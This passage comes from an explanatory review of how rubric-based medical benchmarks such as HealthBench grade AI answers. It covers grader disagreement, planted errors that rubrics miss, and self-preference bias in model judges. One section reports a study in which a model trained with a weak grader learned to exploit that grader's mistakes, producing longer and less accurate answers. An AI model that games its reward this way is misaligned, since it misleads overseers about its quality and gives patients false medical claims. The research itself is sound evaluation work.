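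The gap affects reported findings. Some rubrics anticipated a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, and Agnoli and colleagues report that 22.2% of the Google summaries graded against those rubrics contained such a claim. That figure is based on GPT-4.1's verdicts on conversation-specific criteria.

Macro F1 also does not weight criteria by their points, so overlooking a fault worth −10 counts no more than overlooking a courtesy worth +1. Even a perfect grader can miss a medical error if no criterion covers it.

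Some of the criteria are faulty. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan with the help of eight physicians, and more than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for telling the user what to do as the emergency services arrive, which is good advice. Another, worth −7 points, was cut off after "Uses heavily technical terms like".

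In a conversation with a breastfeeding mother who takes the antidepressant sertraline, one criterion deducted 10 points for suggesting changes such as a skipped or split dose without first advising her to consult her psychiatrist. Another gave 7 points for suggesting a split or skipped dose. A better grader would not fix this, because it would only apply the contradictory criteria more faithfully.

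### A different grader gives a different score

Many teams replace GPT-4.1 with a grader that they can run themselves. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a project to build medical models with fully public training data and code, used Google's downloadable Gemma-4-31B. Gemma's macro F1 against OpenAI's physician verdicts was 0.698, which is almost as high as GPT-4.1's and above the physicians' own 0.672.

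The team then used it to score gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published HealthBench results. They also had a second downloadable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, grade the same answers. In the table, "Hard" is a set of 1,000 conversations that are difficult for models, and "Consensus" covers 3,671 conversations scored only on the consensus criteria.

| Grader | Full | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
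| GPT-4.1 (published by OpenAI) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma's score was 6.9 points higher than the published score on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on Hard, but 6.4 points lower on Consensus. Qwen's score on Hard was more than double the published score, exceeding it by 27.4 points.

OpenAI generated the answers scored in the first row and the MeditronFO team generated those in the other two, but this difference is unlikely to explain the gap. All three rows use gpt-oss-120b at its lowest reasoning setting, and OpenAI reported only 57.6 on the full benchmark and 30.0 on Hard even at the model's highest setting. When Flathers and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 as the grader, they came within half a point of one of OpenAI's published scores on Hard. Gemma and Qwen graded identical answers and still differed by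 9.4 points on the full benchmark.

Differences of this size can reverse a ranking. The best MeditronFO model on the full benchmark scored 56.2 with Gemma as the grader. That is higher than the published score of 53.0 for gpt-oss-120b, but lower than the 59.9 gpt-oss-120b scores when Gemma is the grader.

The check against physicians covers only the consensus criteria, on which Gemma is stricter than GPT-4.1. It therefore could not have revealed that Gemma is more lenient on the criteria written for single conversations. The validation data have no physician verdicts on those criteria, so Gemma may be too lenient or GPT-4.1 may be too strict.

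### Equal agreement, unequal strictness

Even with physician verdicts on every kind of criterion, a high macro F1 would not rule out a large offset. Suppose physicians judge 100 criteria and find that an answer meets 50 of them. Three graders each get 20 verdicts wrong:

| Errors | Criteria marked "met" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrongly passed, 10 wrongly failed | 50 | 0.80 |
| 20 wrongly passed | 70 | 0.79 |
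| 20 wrongly failed | 30 | 0.79 |

If every criterion is worth the same number of points, the three graders score the answer 50%, 70% and 30%. Macro F1 barely distinguishes them because it depends mainly on how many errors a grader makes, while the offset depends on whether those errors cancel out.

Physicians also differ in strictness. According to Borgohain and Mariathas's figures, a typical physician's rate of "met" verdicts is about seven percentage points above or below the average. These differences largely average out across 186 physicians, but a single grader's strictness affects every answer it grades.

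The Japanese study shows the same thing with real graders. Two physicians judged whether one answer to each conversation met its criteria, and a review group settled their disagreements. This produced 997 reference verdicts on 77 conversations, including many on conversation-specific criteria. Hisada and colleagues compared nine grader set-ups, none of them GPT-4.1, with this reference. The table shows the average error in the conversation score for seven of the nine.

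| Grader | Macro F1 | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | −4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −8.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default reasoning | 0.847 | −13.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | −14.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.825 | −8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | −19.2 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −21.9 |

All nine graders were stricter than the physician reference. The top four in the table have almost the same macro F1, but their errors range from −4.6 to −14.1 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B with medium reasoning also have nearly the same macro F1, but Sonnet gives scores that are 11 points lower on average. One possible reason the graders are stricter is the instruction that an answer must meet every part of a criterion, which physicians may apply less literally.

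All nine set-ups also had a higher macro F1 than the 0.756 between the two physicians, but this comparison favours the graders. They were scored against a reference in which the review group had already settled the disputed verdicts, while each physician was scored against a colleague's unsettled verdicts. Against the settled reference, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader, but the reference came largely from their own verdicts, which gave them an advantage. On 52 of the original English conversations, where graders and physicians were both scored against individual physicians' verdicts, the graders that Hisada and colleagues tested scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the 0.728 between physicians.

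### Why subtracting a constant is not enough

Subtracting a grader's average offset from every score is not a reliable correction. For Gemma, subtracting 6.9 points would reproduce the published result on the full benchmark, but it would leave the score on Hard 4.7 points too high and the score on Consensus 13.3 points too low.

Part of the problem is arithmetic. Take only the positive criteria, and suppose physicians would give an answer a share *p* of the points. If the grader wrongly passes a share *f* of the unmet criteria and wrongly fails a share *m* of the met ones, the expected score is

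$$p + f(1-p) - mp$$

If the grader passes 20% of unmet criteria (*f*) and fails 5% of met ones (*m*), an answer that deserves 20% gets 35%, and one that deserves 90% gets 87.5%. The same error rates raise the weak answer's score by 15 points and lower the strong one's by 2.5, because the weak answer has more unmet criteria that the grader can pass by mistake.

This effect may be enough to explain Qwen's results. If one treats GPT-4.1's scores as correct and chooses *f* and *m* to fit Qwen's gaps on the full benchmark and on Hard, the formula predicts a gap of about +2.5 points on Consensus, where the real gap was −0.5. Qwen looks accurate on Consensus mainly because gpt-oss-120b meets about nine in ten of the criteria, so there are few unmet criteria for Qwen to grade leniently.

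For Gemma, the same calculation predicts a gap of +1 point on Consensus, but the actual gap was −6.4 points. Gemma therefore seems to grade the two kinds of criteria differently, as Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude. Correcting its scores would take at least one adjustment for each kind.

A constant correction works better when the conversations and criteria stay the same. Flathers and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same answers by 20 models to 610 mental-health conversations. The three graders ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.95. Gemini's scores were on average 10.9 points higher than GPT-4.1's, and most of what looked like self-preference disappeared once the researchers corrected for such offsets.

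Even here, the gap between Gemini's and GPT-4.1's scores varied with the model being graded, from 8.2 points for Claude Opus 5 to 14.8 for GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest of the 20. Subtracting 10.9 from all of Gemini's scores would bring every model within four points of its GPT-4.1 score. That is accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank the top five, which were within two points of each other.

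Using one grader for every model avoids much of this difficulty, and the MeditronFO team compares models only in this way. Hisada and colleagues tested such comparisons by regrading the answers of nine models with Gemini 3.8 Flash in place of Qwen3.8-27B. The two graders disagreed on 14% of verdicts, but with both graders, models scored about 3.5 points higher on average on the Japanese version than on a plain translation of HealthBench. Absolute scores are harder to trust. Claiming that physicians would give a model 60% of the points requires physician verdicts on a sample of each kind of criterion.

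## Planted medical errors that leave the score unchanged

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often rubric scores miss medical errors. They planted one error at a time in a language model's medical answers and compared the scores before and after. On HealthBench, the score stayed the same in 58% of cases and rose in another 11%.

### One answer in two versions

The original answers came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. It responded to 500 HealthBench conversations and to questions from two other rubric-based benchmarks. One, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks that physicians wrote about clinical work, such as drafting notes or choosing a treatment. The other, LiveMedBench, uses real cases that patients and doctors discussed online.

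Farrow and colleagues defined 13 types of error. Some are factual, such as a wrong dose, diagnosis or treatment, a drug that is unsafe for the patient, or a wrong threshold for acting on a test result. Others misjudge urgency, either by telling a patient who needs care to wait (under-triage) or by sending someone with a minor problem to hospital (over-triage). The list also includes invented studies, unjustified certainty and leaving out a critical step.

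Some types of error don't fit some answers. For example, an answer that mentions no drugs can't contain a wrong dose. Two models therefore had to rate a type of error as suitable for an answer before a third, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made the edit. Its instructions included an example about a patient whose asthma has worsened after a chest infection. The original answer recommends 40 mg of the steroid prednisolone a day for five days. The altered version changes only the dose, to 5 mg, which is too little to treat the attack.

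A program then checked that the edit was small enough, and another model checked that the error was of the intended type, could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. The editing model had no access to the rubric, so it could not deliberately target or avoid the criteria.

Finally, a grader scored the two versions separately with the benchmark's own rubric, one criterion at a time. The grader was GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and LiveMedBench, and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional. The versions differ only in the edit, so differences in style or general quality cannot explain a difference in score.

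### Whether the errors matter to patients

Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a clinical pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs. Two of them looked at each pair, with the change highlighted, and said whether that change could alter the patient's diagnosis or management. They answered "yes" in 80.3% of the 234 reviews.

The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs, barely more than the 68% expected by chance, but agreement varied by type of error. They agreed on only 36% of pairs involving invented evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses or over-triage. In one of these, the planted error was a fictional study supporting a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this would change nothing, while a doctor thought the patient might be more likely to consent to the operation.

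For the other nine types, agreement was 84%, and reviewers said "yes" 87% of the time. Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or a wrong threshold said it could change the patient's care. The question was lenient, because "could" covers unlikely harms, and the reviewers saw no harmless edits for comparison. Even so, it is hard to argue that a rubric can safely ignore wrong doses.

### Measuring whether the score drops

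Each pair has three possible outcomes. The original scores higher (a win), the two versions score the same (a tie), or the altered version scores higher (a loss). Farrow and colleagues combine them into a paired AUROC, which counts a tie as half a win:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{pairs}}$$

If a grader scores the original higher in 30 of 100 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 60, the result is (30 + 60/2) / 100 = 0.60. A grader that always scored the original higher would get 1. One that never noticed an error would get 0.5, but so would one that picked winners at random, so it helps to look at the number of ties as well.

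| Benchmark | Pairs | Original higher | Tie | Altered version higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Some of the wins are due to chance. When GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench pairs again on another day, with the same texts and settings, 13% of them changed between win, tie and loss. If chance helps the altered version about as often as the original, accidental wins are probably about as common as losses, which made up 11.2% of pairs. The planted error would then have lowered the score in only about 20% of pairs. This estimate is rough because some errors can earn points. For instance, telling a patient with a headache to go to hospital may satisfy a criterion about seeking care.

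HealthBench Professional averages 2.2 criteria per question, compared with 11.5 in HealthBench, so an error has fewer chances to affect the score. Within HealthBench, however, questions with more criteria had fewer ties but no better AUROC, because the additional criteria broke ties in both directions.

### Which errors lower the score

The table shows the HealthBench results for 12 of the 13 error types. It leaves out failure to ask for information, which has only six pairs. The last column gives the share of altered answers for which no question-specific criterion concerned the changed content, according to a majority of three models that labelled the criteria.

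| Planted error | Original higher | Altered version higher | Paired AUROC | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 72.8% | 3.7% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 5.6% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Unsafe drug for this patient | 56.7% | 4.6% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Over-triage | 46.6% | 11.6% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Omitted step | 33.6% | 10.6% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 12.7% | 0.593 | 41% |
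| Overgeneralisation | 20.3% | 9.9% | 0.552 | 64% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 11.6% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 17.8% | 9.6% | 0.541 | 79% |
| Additional diagnosis | 19.0% | 14.2% | 0.524 | 80% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 12.3% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 15.6% | 0.516 | 95% |

All the reviewers considered wrong doses and thresholds serious, but these errors rarely lowered the score. The error types ranked similarly on LiveMedBench, where under-triage (0.680) and wrong treatment (0.665) were again the easiest to detect. On HealthBench Professional, no error type with at least 30 pairs exceeded 0.604.

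Farrow and colleagues conclude that the main limit is what the rubric covers. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can expect urgency to matter and include a criterion for it, but can't list every number an answer might get wrong, let alone every study a model might invent.

Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because even when a criterion concerned the changed content, the paired AUROC for that criterion alone was only 0.609. One likely reason is that the labels were broad. A criterion counted as relevant to a wrong dose if it referred to the drug. "Recommends prednisolone" would therefore qualify, but an answer with the wrong dose of 5 mg would still meet it, since the criterion doesn't state the right dose.

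Graders also make mistakes when the criterion is clear. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a model write pairs of answers, one that met a HealthBench criterion and one that violated it. Their grader, the small Qwen2.5-7B, judged both answers correctly in only 37.7% of pairs.

### A missing criterion or missing knowledge

A grader may fail to penalize a planted error because the rubric doesn't mention the fact or because the grader doesn't know it. Farrow and colleagues separated these causes using 490 answer pairs from MedHallu, a collection of medical questions that each have a correct answer and a plausible false one. They left out pairs whose correct answer made sense only alongside the research paper it came from.

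They varied both the grader and the rubric. The generic rubric had 12 criteria that applied to every question, such as "The response must be medically accurate". OpenRubrics, a model that writes rubrics, produced about eight fairly general criteria for each question. RubricHub, another rubric generator, produced about 29 criteria for each question, and these included specific facts. The table gives the paired AUROC for each combination.

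| Grader | Generic rubric | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.626 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.669 | 0.826 |

With the generic rubric, the grader has to rely on its own medical knowledge, and GPT-4.1 did far better than Qwen3-14B. The gap nearly disappeared when RubricHub supplied the facts. Qwen3-14B with a detailed rubric did about as well as GPT-4.1 with a generic one.

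GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the generic rubric, even though the OpenRubrics criteria were written for each question. This is probably because the generic rubric directly covered accuracy, so GPT-4.1 had to use its medical knowledge to grade. The generic rubric's criteria on facts and guidelines produced most of the difference in scores between true and false answers, while those on relevance and completeness contributed little.

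Removing the fact-checking criteria from RubricHub's rubrics for the hardest false answers lowered GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39% of pairs.

RubricHub was given the rest of the abstract that the correct answer came from. A small model that only checks whether one text supports another did nearly as well when given the same abstract. Rubric writers seldom have a source so close to the right answer, so detailed rubrics would probably help less in practice.

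#### Stronger graders on HealthBench

A more capable grader also helped on HealthBench, but only a little. On 2,039 pairs of an original and a version in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had planted errors, the paired AUROC was 0.608 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GLM 5.2 and 0.656 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM scored the original higher in 41% of pairs, against 31% for GPT-4.1, but it also scored the altered version higher more often (17% against 9%). A majority vote of all three graders reached 0.638, less than Gemini alone.

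How much the grader mattered depended on the error. With the same rubric, GPT-4.1 scored 0.512 on additional diagnoses, close to chance, while Gemini scored 0.780. On wrong thresholds, which few criteria cover, all three graders scored between 0.53 and 0.55, so changing the grader seems to make almost no difference there.

Errors were also easier to detect in answers by the weak medical model OpenBioLLM-70B (0.664) than in answers by o3 (0.608). O3's answers were more than twice as long, and errors in longer answers lowered the score less often, but length explained less than half of the difference between the models. If errors are also harder to detect in the answers of newer models, rubrics will miss more errors in the answers people are most likely to trust.

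### Criteria that name the type of error

Farrow and colleagues tried two repairs. For the first, they turned their 13 error types into 13 new criteria, each worth −7 points, and had GPT-4.1 apply all of them to the original and altered HealthBench answers.

| Planted error | Flagged in altered answers | Flagged in the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.6% | 1.1% |
| Over-triage | 86.4% | 0.0% |
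| Wrong treatment | 61.8% | 0.0% |
| Under-triage | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| Wrong dose | 30.8% | 1.4% |
| Wrong threshold | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| Omitted step | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The new criterion detects altered doses better than the ordinary rubric does. Under the ordinary rubric, the original answer outscored the altered one only eight percentage points more often than the reverse, while the new criterion flagged altered answers 29 points more often than originals. The ordinary rubric was much better at detecting omitted steps, probably because physicians had listed what a good answer should contain. The criterion for failing to ask for information was useless because GPT-4.1 flagged about 45% of all the original answers under it.

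The result for invented evidence, which looks the best, is misleading. The researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 altered answers with real ones published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 flagged 29 of the 30 answers as fabricated. In one case, its output gave the reason that the study could not exist because 2026 was in the future. With real studies from before 2024, it still flagged eight out of ten. GPT-4.1 apparently flagged any specific study it did not recognise. It may have flagged few of the original answers only because few of them cited such studies.

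Adding this criterion to a benchmark would penalize models that cite genuine recent research. The criteria also work only for errors that someone anticipated, and in this test they matched the planted errors exactly.

### Checking claims against search results

The second repair gives the grader outside evidence. Farrow and colleagues used a simplified version of SAFE, a fact-checking method from Google DeepMind. GPT-4.1 splits each answer into about 32 separate claims and writes a Google query for each. It then decides whether the search results support each claim.

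In 380 HealthBench pairs, the two responses had tied under the ordinary rubric, so the planted error had not affected the score. GPT-4.1 picked out the error as a claim in 88.7% of these pairs and found the claim unsupported in 87.5% of those cases, for an overall detection rate of about 78%.

However, the same check flagged the original text in 55.3% of pairs. If a user saw equal numbers of original and altered passages, only about 58% of the flags would fall on altered ones. The method was most useful for invented evidence, where it caught every planted error but also flagged 54% of the originals. For wrong thresholds, it caught 61% of the errors and flagged 53% of the originals, so it barely distinguished altered passages from original ones.

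#### Original answers that nobody had verified

Some of those flags on original text may be correct, because o3 wrote the originals and no clinician had confirmed that they were free of errors. Verifying them would have meant checking 16,000 claims (500 answers with 32 claims each).

The main experiment works even if the original answers contain errors. Any mistake o3 had already made elsewhere in an answer appears in both versions, and the altered version still has an additional error that should lower its score. A fact-checker's usefulness, however, depends on how often it raises false alarms, and the 55.3% could be mostly false alarms or could include many real errors by o3. Physicians could settle this by checking a sample of the flagged claims. Until someone does, the 78% detection rate doesn't justify using the method on real answers.

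Relying on web search for evidence may also be part of the problem, because a search can return poor sources, or nothing about a narrow clinical point. The researchers considered MedScore, which can check facts against a collection of medical texts, but it split each answer into about 170 claims and would have exceeded their budget.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same paired design with better evidence. The texts were logs of AI agents working in a test patient-record system, for example ordering potassium after looking up a blood test. Each correct original had passed two automatic checks, so a flag on it was very likely a false alarm. Ghafouri planted 416 faults, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test, and had six openly available models grade the logs.

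Graders that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct logs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. When they also checked the agent's actions step by step, they still flagged 39%. When they were also given the data the record system had returned, they flagged only 7% and caught far more of the faults. A patient's record is much easier to check against than the web because it contains the exact value the agent should have used, but many HealthBench questions have no such record.

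### Rubric scores as training rewards

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training then doesn't discourage errors that leave the score unchanged, and it can encourage the model to add more advice, because each extra piece may meet another criterion.

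Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical prompts with rubrics. They trained one version with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader. They then checked both versions with a panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

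With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the model increasingly learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. The three-member panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277, even as the scores GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score reached about 0.32 without a clear decline.

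Both graders made similar mistakes. They accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited statements that the answer only implied, or mistook a related idea for the required one. Splitting criteria that have several parts might reduce the first problem. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), regrading the same answers with these criteria split changed the scores of affected conversations by up to 15.9 percentage points.

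A better grader did not solve the deeper problem. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three panel models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
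|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had almost tripled in length and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics, in which 90.2% of the weight was for including particular content and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%. When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, completeness rose by 0.84 points and factual correctness fell by 0.42, about half the drop in the table.

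The judges in this comparison were language models, and their prompt told them to count false claims and mark down long answers that contained several. That instruction may have exaggerated the fall in the overall rating. The researchers also trained only one model per setting and did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would prevent the decline. Still, a decline is consistent with what Farrow and colleagues found, since a model lowers its score only slightly by adding a wrong dose to an otherwise thorough answer.

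*MetaRubric* (2026) tests a partial remedy. It describes graders that give high marks for a criterion even when the required information is missing, and it adds explicit checks for that information while also adapting the rubric during training. On medical tasks, this gave better results than training with fixed rubrics. These checks stop a model from earning points for content it left out, but they don't catch false statements that no criterion covers. Catching those would require either a general penalty for errors, with a grader knowledgeable enough to apply it, or a reliable source to check the answer against.

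## Models that favour their own medical answers

Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text too highly, can change which model comes first in a comparison because it helps only some of them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured it by having eight models answer physicians' questions and then rank all eight answers with the models' names removed. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by an average of 1.22 places.

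### Eight models ranking the same answers

Practising US physicians had submitted the 620 questions to OpenEvidence, an online service for clinical questions. The Stanford team had two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line answer every question once, in the role of a specialist in the relevant field.

The same eight models then acted as graders. For each question, a grader received all eight answers in random order. It scored each one from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, and then ranked the answers from first to eighth without ties. The ranking did not have to follow the scores.

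The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares where a model ranks its own answer with where the other graders rank that same answer. For model *j*, it is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

Here *r*ₖⱼ is the rank that grader *k* gives to model *j*'s answer, where 1 is best. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven graders give that answer an average rank of 4.9, the bias is 4.9 − 2 = +2.9. A model that ranks its own answers the same as the other graders do on average has a bias of 0.

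All eight graders rank the same answers, so a model can't get a high self-preference value just by writing good answers. Ranking also removes differences in leniency between graders, because even a grader that scores every answer highly can rank only one first.

In the table, the win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a grader ranked its own answer above a competitor's. The two columns of average places are derived from the study's win rates and overall ranks. The difference between them doesn't always exactly match the bias shown, because Ansari and colleagues also corrected the bias for the order in which answers appeared.

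| Grader | Own answer's place, own ranking | Same answer's place, other seven | Answer Rank Bias | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.67 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.65 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.07 | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.61 | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.71 | +0.68 | 56.8% |
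| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.47 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.03 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

The two GPT graders had the largest bias. That matters because OpenAI's models are the most common graders of medical text, although this study did not include GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Bias varied much less by medical field than by grader. The average ranged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, a difference that chance could explain.

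### Why win rates mislead

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time. Most of those wins reflect a view shared by the other seven graders, who gave its answers an average place of 2.01, better than any other model's. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time, but it still placed its answers slightly higher than the other graders did.

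Answer Rank Bias measures how far a grader moves its own answer, but it is a poor guide to whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus has the stronger preference, because their maximum possible biases differ. The other graders placed Opus's answers at 2.01, so its bias could not exceed 1.01, and it reached 0.97. They placed Sol's answers at 4.67, so its bias could have been as high as 3.67.

Raw scores are even less reliable. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on the five-point scale than the other graders did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competitors. Its scores were probably low because it is strict with every answer. Terra had the second-largest rank bias of the eight graders, but would have looked like the most self-critical if only scores had been compared.

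Ansari and colleagues published these results before completing their blinded physician review. The rankings therefore show that a model ranks its own answers differently than the other models do, but not which ranking is correct. If Opus did write the best answer nearly every time, its own ranking was accurate and the other models underrated it. Sol may also have included a correct point that the other seven models didn't credit. The eight models' rankings of their own answers are unlikely to all be accurate, since several models often rank themselves first on the same question. But only physicians' rankings could show how much of each model's bias is a mistake.

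### Conversations with a simulated patient

The Stanford team repeated the test with 200 teaching cases in which each model played the doctor. Mistral Small, whose developer had no candidate in the study, played the patient. Each conversation had eight turns, four each for the doctor and patient, and the graders ranked the doctors after every two turns.

The average bias was between +0.53 and +0.62 places at all four conversation lengths, with no clear trend, and was about half as large as for written answers. All eight graders favoured their own conversations at every length, although three of the 32 results were too small to rule out chance. Sol (+0.89) and Terra (+0.84) again had the highest averages. Self-preference may be weaker in conversations because a doctor's turn is often a short question, which leaves less room for a recognisable style or distinctive medical opinion.

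Qwen 3.5 122B's bias towards its own answers depended little on their quality. The eight graders together ranked it first after two turns and last after eight turns, and its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Yet it kept ranking its own conversations 0.38 to 0.62 places higher than the other graders did.

### Favouring a relative

In the Stanford study, graders also ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher, on average, than graders from other families ranked them. This figure combines each grader's ranking of its own answer with its ranking of the answer from the other model in its family, so Ansari and colleagues say they cannot tell whether graders favour the other model's answer as well as their own.

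The two published averages allow a rough separation of a model's preference for its own answers from its preference for its sibling's. Let *a* be the advantage an answer gets from the model that wrote it, and *b* the advantage it gets from that model's sibling, both compared with the six graders from other families. The family figure is the average of the two, so (*a* + *b*)/2 = 1.27. The self-preference figure of 1.22 compares a model with seven others, one of which is its sibling, so *a* − *b*/7 = 1.22. These equations give about 1.39 for *a* and 1.16 for *b*, so on average a model favoured its sibling's answers almost as much as its own.

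*Who Judges Matters* found the same tendency on general, non-medical questions. Graders from four families of downloadable models gave their own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more support than graders from the other families gave those same answers. Comparing each grader's support for its own family with its support for other families can hide this preference. By that measure, Qwen seemed heavily biased (16 points) and Yi, a Chinese model line, seemed unbiased (−0.4 points), mostly because Qwen wrote better answers. When the researchers compared different graders' support for the same answers, both families showed a preference of 7.6 points.

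### Hidden names and objective criteria

Hiding the writers' names from the graders made no useful difference to the bias. When Ansari and colleagues had the graders rank the answers to 200 of the questions again with every name visible, the average bias fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15.

The rubric did not protect against self-preference either. When the graders ranked answers to 100 questions by overall quality, without the five criteria, the bias was +1.26. Removing the criteria changed the rankings very little in general, and graders preferred the same answer in 91.5% of pairs with and without them. However, the criteria were broad, such as "How factually accurate is the response?", and left the grader plenty of freedom.

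Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for self-preference using criteria that leave no room for opinion. Twelve models wrote computer code and then judged whether each model's code would pass particular tests. A program had already run the tests, so the right verdicts were known. The researchers measured how often a grader wrongly judged failed tests as passed. They divided this rate for the grader's own code by its rate for code from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

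As a grader, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed (128 of 337), compared with 1.9% for unrelated models' code, a ratio of 20. Part of this gap exists because a strong programmer's errors are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with gpt-oss-120B, another strong OpenAI model, on tests that both had failed, the ratio was about 7.

Self-preference was much weaker in a second test, where the models had to follow simple instructions that were easy to check, such as avoiding commas. Most of the 12 graders had ratios slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above it. Objective criteria seem to help most when the grader can verify them without difficult reasoning, which many medical criteria require.

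On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues had no correct verdicts, so they used the majority vote of five models from different families as the reference. After correcting for how strictly GPT-5 graded all models, they found that it scored its own answers 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, favoured its own answers by 10.9 points. The two Llama 4 models showed no clear self-preference.

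A bonus of 4.6 points could easily change the order of leading models. In the mental-health test by Flathers and colleagues, the top five models scored within two points of each other. The true bonus may be larger, because the reference vote included a model from GPT-5's family. When the researchers removed that family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67. GPT-4.1, the standard HealthBench grader, was not among the 12 models.

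Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was considerably stronger when a grader compared two texts directly than when it checked one text against a list of criteria. Longer reasoning did not reduce self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded simple instructions more accurately when it reasoned first, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. The uncertainty around these ratios is large, so the increase may be partly due to chance.

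### Familiar text

If hiding names doesn't remove the preference, something in the text must trigger it, possibly its predictability. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is under those probabilities. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generates mostly words to which it assigns a high probability.

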